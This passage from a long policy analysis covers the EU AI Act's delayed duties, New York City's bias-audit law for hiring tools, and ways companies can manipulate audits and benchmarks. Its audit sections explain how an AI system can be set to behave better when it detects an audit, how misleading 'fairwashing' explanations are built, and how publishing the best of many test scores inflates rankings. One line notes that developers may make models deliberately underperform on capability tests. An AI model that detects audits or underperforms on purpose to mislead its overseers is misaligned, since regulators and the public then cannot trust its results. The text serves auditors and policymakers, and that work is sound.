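Most of the manoeuvres under the Act have been predicted but not yet observed. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until these duties apply, no provider has to register an exemption, so nobody can yet count how many providers claim one or how many of those claims are wrong. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so developers already have a reason to watch the threshold.

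| Behaviour | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Adding a human reviewer or conventional software to leave the Act's scope | Predicted, with a precedent in US medical software |
| Presenting commercial work as research | Predicted, with precedents in whaling and US patent law |
| Claiming openness while restricting a model | Observed in the industry, but not shown to be a response to the Act |
| Selling general-purpose products to schools | Observed, but not shown to be a response to the Act |
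| Defining a product's purpose narrowly | Predicted, with a precedent in EU data protection law |
| Training smaller or distilled models | Observed, but developers have strong commercial reasons to do it anyway |
| Wrongly claiming the Article 6(3) exemption | Predicted, since the duties have yet to apply |

In a precedent from data protection law, Microsoft told students who wanted information about their data that their school was responsible for it. A large supplier can thus pass a duty to a customer that knows less about the product, although the roles under that law differ from those in the AI Act.

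In the ambiguous rows, behaviour alone does not reveal motive, because a company that releases a small model or sells a chatbot to a school acts the same way whether it is thinking of the Act or only of its customers. Internal emails or a sudden cluster of models at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could reveal the motive, but Yew and colleagues cite neither.

The postponement already gives vendors a reason to release high-risk systems before the duties begin. A system on the market by then does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. According to a recital in the Omnibus, releasing one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor could therefore rush out a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without the checks required for a rival's tool released a month later. Because products in this field age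 quickly, the vendor would gain most from a simple tool that rarely needs more than minor updates. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

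## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

New York City has required employers to test hiring software for bias since July 2023, whereas the EU's duties for such software will not apply until December 2027. The city also leaves each employer to decide whether the law covers it, so New York offers early evidence of what companies do with that choice. Few have published an audit, but it is much harder to tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

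### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

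These duties fall on the employer even if a vendor built the tool and arranged the audit. The duties apply to jobs based at least partly in a New York office and to remote jobs attached to one, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity can keep using the tool if it publishes the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the theory was that applicants would read the audits and avoid biased tools, which would push employers towards fairer software.

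### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software sends 50 of the men and 42 of the women to an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
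|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |

Lawyers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a lower figure suggests that a practice may be discriminatory and deserves investigation. The ratio alone does not establish whether illegal discrimination occurred.

Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of the department's invented examples, women have a ratio of 0.82 but Asian women only 0.33. The example includes 12 Asian women, so the low figure could easily be due to chance. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

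If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a serious disparity. An employer with 1,000 applicants might interview only the 50 with the highest scores, and a group could have an impact ratio of 1.00 with no members among those 50.

### How employers place themselves outside the law

The Council's text covers software whose output is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read broadly, that could include any score that recruiters take seriously. The department's final rule narrowed the definition to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

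Suppose a bank judges applicants by a software score, a written test and an interview. The law covers the software if the score counts for 40 per cent and the others for 30 per cent each, but not if each counts for a third, because the score then no longer outweighs the other two. This is so even though the software and the applicants are the same. Only the bank knows which weights it chose, and it may not know whether its recruiters follow them.

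Under New York City's law, a recommendation counts as an output just as a score does. To avoid the law, the insurer in the hypothetical city would do better to claim that its recruiters gave something else more weight than the tool's output.

Employers began making such claims almost at once. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) reported that several clients of the auditor Paul White dropped their audits after the final rule came out, saying that people were involved enough in their decisions. The lawyer James Sherer had heard similar reasoning from other organisations.

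The reasoning is weakest when software does the initial screening. K.C. Halm, another lawyer, pointed out that if a tool leaves only 30 CVs for people to read, the employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject the rest. The department's guide supports Halm's point because it counts screening at any stage as an employment decision. Large employers also receive more applications than recruiters can easily read. In a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and needed data analytics to process them.

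Employers can lawfully stop using their hiring tools, either for New York jobs or altogether. Some considered the first option and others took the second, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

Sherer also described a narrow reading of the duty to publish, under which employers would only have to show the audit to active candidates. This would spare companies scrutiny from journalists and rival firms' lawyers, but it is hard to reconcile with the Council's text, which requires employers to make the summary "publicly available" on a website.

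### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work. They covered 391 employers, spent up to 30 minutes on each, and checked company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then verified what the students found and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

They found audits from 18 employers, or 5 per cent, and notices from 13. Eleven employers had both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

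Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. The study therefore does not show that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. It lists seven possible explanations for the result, which have quite different legal consequences.

| Why a search may find nothing | Likely legal position |
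|---|---|
| The employer uses no covered tool | It has no duty |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Non-compliance |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Avoidance, avoision or a violation, depending on how staff use the tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Non-compliance if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | A violation, and evasion if it means to hide them |
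| It sends its notices by email or post | Lawful for the notices, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Lawful only if they are clear and conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check, and companies whose answers would not embarrass them were probably more willing to reply. Even a published audit does not prove that the law applies. One employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law's definition.

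The sample also consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Still, trained students with half an hour per company often could not find the documents that did exist, and few real applicants would search for that long.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer search, which had found 44 reports by early November 2024. These contained 116 separate audits of particular tools and positions. The search found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

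They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applications. The gap does not measure how many companies broke the law, because some of that software may only store CVs and schedule interviews, and some of the companies may give the software's scores too little weight for the law to apply.

An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but for 25 audit reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

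Wright and colleagues found nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of their audits had at least one. Much of the apparent disagreement about how fair the tools are arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. An audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent.

Missing data makes either figure less reliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

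selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose 20 more people applied for the job in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 42 ÷ 120, or 35 per cent, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If it selected them all, the rate would be 62 ÷ 120 and the ratio 1.03. On the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in sex and race, 28 per cent could be.

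Some audits contain very little evidence about the employer that posted them. The rule lets employers pool their data, so an audit may mostly describe other companies' applicants. It also allows invented test data where real data is too scarce. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about how a tool treats people.

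### Audits that employers keep private

Wright and colleagues also draw on a companion study's interviews with auditors. In the auditors' experience, many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, which would help explain why the published ratios look so good.

The interviews are anonymous, and auditors gain if people think the law needs stricter enforcement, but one case offers some independent support. An employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, and did not respond when the researchers asked about it. The employer may have stopped using the tool, although the rule requires employers to keep a summary online for six months after the last use.

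An employer has a reason to keep a bad audit private. The city's law does not punish low ratios, but an applicant who sues for discrimination can use them as evidence. Wright and colleagues think lawyers "may advise" clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing a bad audit. They infer this from the incentives and do not cite a lawyer who gave such advice.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recommends getting a compliant audit, posting it and keeping careful records. It also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep their advice confidential. Such a review may lead an employer to correct a flawed audit, but it may also warn the employer about bias without giving rejected applicants anything they can easily use in court.

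### The Comptroller's test of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line. They called 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits.

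A better helpline would solve only part of the problem. The department asks people who complain to name the tool, but employers do not have to name it in their published audits. An applicant who received no notice may not know that software made the decision.

The Comptroller also checked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and the data. These are the staff's assessments, not court findings, and one company may account for several.

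All 32 companies had already published audits, and the department found them through lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how well the department reviews published audits, but not how well it finds employers that post none. The department's use of these lists also suggests that an employer with a flawed audit was more likely to attract its attention by publishing the audit than by publishing none.

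The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Its lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since it had barely looked at silent employers. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to fix the complaint process, monitor whether audits are up to date and use the city's technical experts. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

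### Whether breaking the law pays

An employer that cares only about money complies when pF ≥ b, where p is the probability of being penalised, F is the size of the penalty, and b is the gain from not complying. For New York, the law sets the penalties, the Comptroller's review allows a rough estimate of p, and the rest has to be assumed.

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The calculation below assumes that an employer uses one tool every day, commits one violation a day and pays $500 for the first. It ignores penalties for missing notices. It also assumes that a proper audit and the related legal work cost $20,000 a year (b), a figure invented for illustration.

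To estimate p, we can assume that all 17 potential violations were real and that the one problem the department found was among them. Its chance of spotting a violation in a company it reviewed was then 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent. If the department instead waits for phone complaints, and we assume that somebody complains about every offender, that one call in four gets through, and that the department then has the same 1-in-17 chance, the result is 1 in 68, or 1.5 per cent. Assuming a complaint about every offender is very generous, because the department received hardly any complaints.

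| Violations the city charges | F | pF if it reviews every employer | pF if it waits for calls | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $500 | $29 | $7 | Impossible |
| 30 days at the maximum | $44,000 | $2,588 | $647 | 45% |
| A year at the minimum | $182,500 | $10,735 | $2,684 | 11% |
| A year at the maximum | $546,500 | $32,147 | $8,037 | 3.7% |

Daily penalties therefore make a great difference. A single $500 fine could not deter this employer even if the city caught every offender, but a year of maximum daily fines would deter it if the chance of being caught were at least 3.7 per cent. Fines reach such high totals only if the city proves many days of use and charges for all of them. If the city treats the first contact as a warning and drops the matter once the employer posts an audit, F is close to zero.

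Failing to notify candidates could raise an employer's fines much further. Each missed notice is a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants might owe another $500,000 even at the lowest rate of $500 per violation. But Wright and colleagues think it unclear whether the city would count violations by applicant, job posting or tool.

The result also changes for an employer that expects a bad audit. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software rejected older applicants. If publishing low ratios added ten percentage points to the chance of a similar settlement, not publishing would save the employer an expected $36,500 more, and b would rise to $56,500. Even with maximum fines for a whole year, p would have to be at least 10.3 per cent to deter that employer, and none of the expected penalties in the table would be enough.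 The law is therefore weakest against employers with the most biased tools, because they have the most to lose by publishing.

None of these penalties applies to an employer that sets its weights so that the software never outranks another criterion, and sticks to them.

### Changes in 2026

The department has become more aggressive since the Comptroller's review. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year. Levine used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In an autumn speech, he set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

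WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Investigators will have to divide their time between hiring tools and personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The extra staff would raise p most if they investigated employers that publish nothing. The department declined to seek out violations this way when it answered the Comptroller, but that was before Levine took over.

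In *Local Law 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study could at least show how many employers use such tools, which nobody currently knows.

Wright and colleagues would make a more basic change by applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Investigators could then tell whether the law applies by examining the software. Employers would lose a reason to rely on the software less, which is a drawback if the law now leads them to do so. But the city has no routine way to check whether it does, so the broader definition seems better. Gerchick and colleagues would also have employers send every audit to the enforcing agency for a public archive, so that nobody could quietly replace or remove one.

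Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in Illinois and Connecticut. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about a tool if its output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, but will not require an audit. Employers there will still be able to dispute what "substantial" means.

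## Audits that the audited company can manipulate

An audit protects people only if the audited system treats the auditor's cases as it treats everyone else's. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests than on the road, and a company could similarly program an AI system to behave better when audited. The company could also run honest tests and publish only the best result, as critics accused Meta of doing with its Llama 4 models in 2025.

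### Volkswagen's test software

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that could recognise an emissions test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the cars' software turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It could do this because the official test followed a fixed procedure that no ordinary driver would reproduce.

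Volkswagen admitted installing "defeat device" software in nearly half a million cars, Yacobucci told the US Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015). US law bans such devices, so this was evasion. In response, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add checks to find them, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

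To do the same with AI, a company must either recognise the test or control what the auditor tests or the public sees. Recognising the test is often easier than it was for Volkswagen. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. The auditor's questions may also arrive all at once through a connection built for the audit. The company can then change the model's answers before sending them, without altering the model itself.

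*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report of a similar case involving Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams than they would have found with other search terms, so the platforms seemed cleaner than they were.

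Other incidents are harder to interpret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention faulty data that Meta gave to researchers, and a study of Facebook's recommendations during which the algorithm behaved differently than it had before. Errors and routine product changes could explain both. The theory of how companies could manipulate audits is therefore much more developed than the evidence that they do.

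### What an auditor's questions leave open

Most of this theory concerns black-box audits, in which the auditor sends cases to a model and sees only its answers. The usual measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates. (The impact ratio in hiring audits divides one rate by the other instead.)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The auditor submits 20 applications from each group, and the software selects 10 from each.

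| Applications | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| All others | 40 of 80 | 24 of 80 | 20 points | 0.60 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 16 points | 0.68 |

The audit finds perfect equality, although the overall impact ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold. If the company selected all the men outside the auditor's sample and none of the women outside it, the selection rates would be 90 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women. The company could hide any gap of up to 80 percentage points in favour of either sex, because the auditor's 40 answers would be the same.

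Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turned the idea into a standard for audits. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every model h that gives the audited answers

Here μ(h) is the true gap of model h, and m is the auditor's estimate. An ordinary random sample can estimate the current model's gap accurately and still fail this standard. In Yan and Zhang's example, the auditor checks a random half of one group. The company can then change how the model treats the other half, shifting the gap by up to 50 points.

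Yan and Zhang's solution depends on knowing what kind of model the company uses. Suppose a tool selects everyone whose test score, from 0 to 100, reaches a cut-off. An auditor who knows this can find the cut-off with seven questions by halving the possible range each time, and then no other model fits the company's answers. Yan and Zhang's best method is similar. At each step, it considers the least helpful answer each question could get, and asks the question for which that answer leaves the least work to do. It stops when the remaining possible models differ by at most 2ε. This takes too much computation for realistic models, so they also designed a faster method that needs only slightly more questions.

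The drawback is that this approach assumes the auditor knows the family of models and the company keeps to it. A large neural network can memorise almost any set of answers, so knowing that a company uses one rules out very little. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, no choice of questions does better than random sampling. Auditing takes many questions even when nobody cheats, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a lower limit on the number needed to compare several groups.

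More questions do help, and Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated by how much. In their model the company must keep its answers on the audited cases but may change all the others. For two groups of equal size s, it can always increase the gap by at least

(N − B) ÷ s

B is the number of cases the auditor can check. N is the number of decisions the company would want to reverse, which here are the certified model's rejections of men and selections of women. If that model selected 50 men and 50 women, N is 100. An auditor who can check 40 cases then cannot rule out an increase of (100 − 40) ÷ 100, or 60 points.

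Even that figure assumes that the auditor asks only about rejected men and selected women, which would give a badly distorted picture of the model. If the auditor instead checks equal numbers of men and women and the sample has to show the model's true gap of zero, the increase rises to (100 − 20) ÷ 100, or the 80 points in the example. A representative sample is the natural choice for measuring a gap, but it protects less against later changes to the model.

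These are worst cases. A company that rejected nine women in ten would soon attract attention even without an audit, and real models cannot always treat similar applicants so differently. When Verma and colleagues tested the manipulation with actual models, using data on students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the gaps stayed below the theoretical limits. Larger audits reduced the manipulation but did not eliminate it. The 16-point gap in the table is a more realistic danger than the 80-point one because it would be easy to miss.

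### Fairwashing

A regulator may ask a company to explain its model as well as test it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company can find an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

The method uses a common way of explaining a complex model, which is to build a simple one that imitates it. The simple model might be a short list of rules, such as "if the applicant has a degree and five years' experience, select". Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the original. Many different lists can have high fidelity, and some are fairer than others. A program called LaundryML searches for lists that minimise

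(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

The error is the share of cases where the list disagrees with the original model, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set how heavily the search weighs fairness and brevity. A dishonest company can then choose the most convenient list and present it as the logic of its system.

In the hiring example, the software selected 50 men and 34 women. A rule list could copy all but eight of the software's decisions and, in those eight, select women the software had rejected. Its fidelity would be 192 out of 200, or 96 per cent, but it would select 42 women, raising the impact ratio from 0.68 to 0.84. An auditor who saw only the list and its fidelity would probably think the explanation good and the tool acceptable.

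Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues tested LaundryML on US census data about income and on records of reoffending in Florida. They found rule lists that closely matched the decisions of unfair models but were considerably fairer. A company that is free to choose how it explains its model can present such a list without falsifying any data. This fails if the auditor can calculate selection rates from the original model's decisions, so it is most dangerous where a law accepts an explanation in place of those decisions.

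*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that a misleading explanation can also fit later decisions that the company did not use to build it, so checking the explanation on new cases does not reliably expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring the range of unfairness among all the high-fidelity explanations. If the range is wide, a single reassuring explanation is weak evidence that the company's decisions are fair.

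### Checking the answers against outside knowledge

An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is more likely to notice false ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor who has a set of labelled cases, such as posts that any reasonable moderation system should allow. The auditor accuses the company of manipulation if the company's answers disagree with the labels too often.

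The auditor must keep the labels secret, because a company that knows them can pick answers that are both fair and close enough to the labels to pass the audit. This is a practical problem because the obvious source of labelled cases is a public dataset, which the company can also see.

Secret labels still leave room for manipulation because even honest models make mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate some disagreement with the labels. In the experiments, honest models disagreed with the labels in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases. If an auditor tests 200 cases from each of two groups and tolerates 20 per cent disagreement, the limit is 80 cases. A company whose honest model gets 40 wrong can then falsify another 40 answers. Each falsified answer can shrink the measured gap between the groups by half a percentage point, so the company can hide 20 points of the gap.

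The experiments used US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, and the simulated companies could typically hide 10 to 20 points of unfairness. Larger audits reduced this almost to zero for one easy task, recognising whether a person was smiling, but some unfairness remained hidden in the other tasks even with 5,000 cases. The most effective manipulations were standard methods for making a model fairer, which the simulated company applied only to the auditor's cases. A real company with the skill to cheat in this way could therefore use the same methods to make its product fairer, if it were willing to accept lower accuracy or profit.

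The test cannot detect this manipulation if the auditor's own labels show equal rates for both groups, because making the answers fairer then never moves them too far from the labels. It works best when the labels show unequal rates and perfectly equal answers look suspicious. But a company that had honestly equalised its selection rates would also give equal answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues avoid false accusations by assuming that an honest model always agrees well enough with the labels. That assumption may not hold where the labels record past discrimination.

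Godinot and colleagues approach the problem by hiding which cases matter. They first show how little a company has to change when it knows. To hide one percentage point of unfairness in a balanced audit of 400 cases, it needs to falsify two answers. The auditor can include "canaries", cases whose true answers it has already obtained, perhaps by using the service as an ordinary customer. The chance of catching the company is then

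1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

where m is the number of false answers, n is the number of cases, k is the number of canaries and q is the chance that the company cannot recognise a canary. With 20 canaries that the company cannot recognise, two false answers in 400 give a 10 per cent chance of detection. Hiding 20 points takes 40 false answers and raises the chance to 88 per cent. Canaries are thus good at catching large lies and poor at catching small ones.

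In the new protocol, the company must answer a much larger set of cases and commit to those answers. The auditor then retrieves only some of them, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to keep the company from learning which ones. A company that wants to be confident of passing has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it easier to catch. Godinot and colleagues say the protocol adds little computation and requires no change to the model.

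The company still knows that an audit is taking place and could answer the whole set with a fairer model than the one it normally uses. Only the canaries would reveal this. Canaries are easy to obtain for a public chatbot but much harder to obtain for a hiring tool that only employers can use. The protocol also depends on the auditor being honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) is one of the first studies of audits shared among several parties, some of whom cannot be trusted.

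### Llama 4 and the LMArena ranking

A company that chooses which results to publish can mislead people without saying anything false. The best-documented AI example involves LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to give each model a score, adjusted for the strength of its opponents, and developers advertise high scores.

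On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, including one called Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, enough for second place. The version that people could download was different. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta had optimised the experimental version for conversation.

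LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

The Verge concluded that Meta had not broken any explicit rule. Meta had also disclosed that the version was experimental, though only in a few words that many readers missed, so this was avoision of a private website's rules. The disclosure counts in Meta's favour, but developers use rankings to choose a model, and they could not get the version that had earned the score.

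Later remarks from inside Meta strengthened the criticism. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in an interview excerpted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to top the ranking, and that the released model ranked lower because it had not been tuned this way. He meant this as a warning about benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was in a position to know, but he was also leaving on bad terms to found a rival company.

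### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks after Meta released Llama 4, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the company had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release, or 43 counting LMArena's separate ranking for vision models. Google had tested ten in the same months. Developers could withdraw private variants without publishing their scores.

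Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes with Meta and had its own complaints about LMArena. They disclosed this, and also that Cohere had submitted private variants for the study. In one test, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the study. It said that any developer could test private variants if there was capacity, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere had tested more models before release than OpenAI or xAI. It also argued that the two scores for the identical model were within the normal margin of error. This last point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can enter a model several times and keep the best score benefits from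 this kind of error.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Their scores still differ by chance because different people vote on them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, any one variant has a 97.72 per cent chance of scoring less than two standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all 27 do so is

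0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.54

There is therefore a 46 per cent chance that at least one scores higher than that. On average, the best score is 2.00 standard deviations above the mean, even though all the variants are equally good.

The equivalent in points depends on the number of votes. If the margins for Cohere's identical models are the usual 95 per cent margins, they suggest a standard deviation of about 11 points. LMArena's simulation found an advantage of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes per variant, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points.

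| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | In points, if the standard deviation is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

A model with a 22-point lead wins only about 53 per cent of contests, but that lead can move it up several places where scores are close. Zuckerberg attributed the released Maverick model's lower rank to the missing tuning, so luck was not the only factor.

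Singh and colleagues gave much larger figures, but they were inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the text gives 50 points for 20. LMArena replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that such figures depend entirely on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. It also objected that the figures mixed chance with real differences in quality, which a benchmark is meant to detect.

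This second objection is valid but limited. Real improvements last as new votes come in, whereas lucky scores drift back towards the true level. But a variant can be better at pleasing LMArena's voters without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not people, judged that test.

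Willison, an independent researcher, thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, that developers could hide their other scores. LMArena (2025) later updated its policy, in May. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel before release, the score now counts as "provisional" until the public version has received 2,000 new votes. This corrects fairly well for lucky scores, but it does not reveal how the other variants did. Singh and colleagues had wanted LMArena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time.

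### What carries over to legal rules

Laws that rely on benchmarks or test results can have the same weaknesses as the LMArena leaderboard, though a leaderboard is not a legal audit. No law required Meta to enter LMArena, no regulator relied on Meta's score, and nobody lost a legal protection because of the score.

The simplest problem is that the tested version of a system may not be the one people use. If a vendor tunes a special version of a hiring tool for the auditor, or updates the tool a month later, the certificate is weak evidence about the version in use. The rule has to identify the tested version and specify which changes require a new test.

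A company can also make a failing product appear to pass by publishing only its best audit result. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.70. An employer commissions five honest audits, each on a separate sample of 100 men and 100 women, and publishes only the highest ratio. The standard deviation of the ratio is about 0.12 for samples of this size, and the best of five results is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The published ratio would therefore be about 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

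Where a high score brings extra duties, a developer has the opposite incentive and may make its model deliberately underperform on capability tests.

LMArena's best defence is that new votes keep correcting a lucky score, but a law that accepts one result from a fixed set of questions has no such correction. Such a law could require companies to register each test before running it and report every result, though this depends on companies being honest about how many tests they ran. It could instead have the regulator retest the chosen version on new cases. This avoids relying on the company's honesty, but somebody has to pay for the new test and keep the questions secret.

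## Crash reporting by Cruise and Tesla

US regulators rely largely on the companies that make or run self-driving cars to report crashes on public roads. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, filed a report that left out the worst part of a crash in San Francisco. Tesla sent many federal crash reports months late, and in 2025 the regulator began to examine why. Tesla also did not have to send California any reports on its customers' cars, because it classifies their software as driver assistance.

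### Federal and state duties

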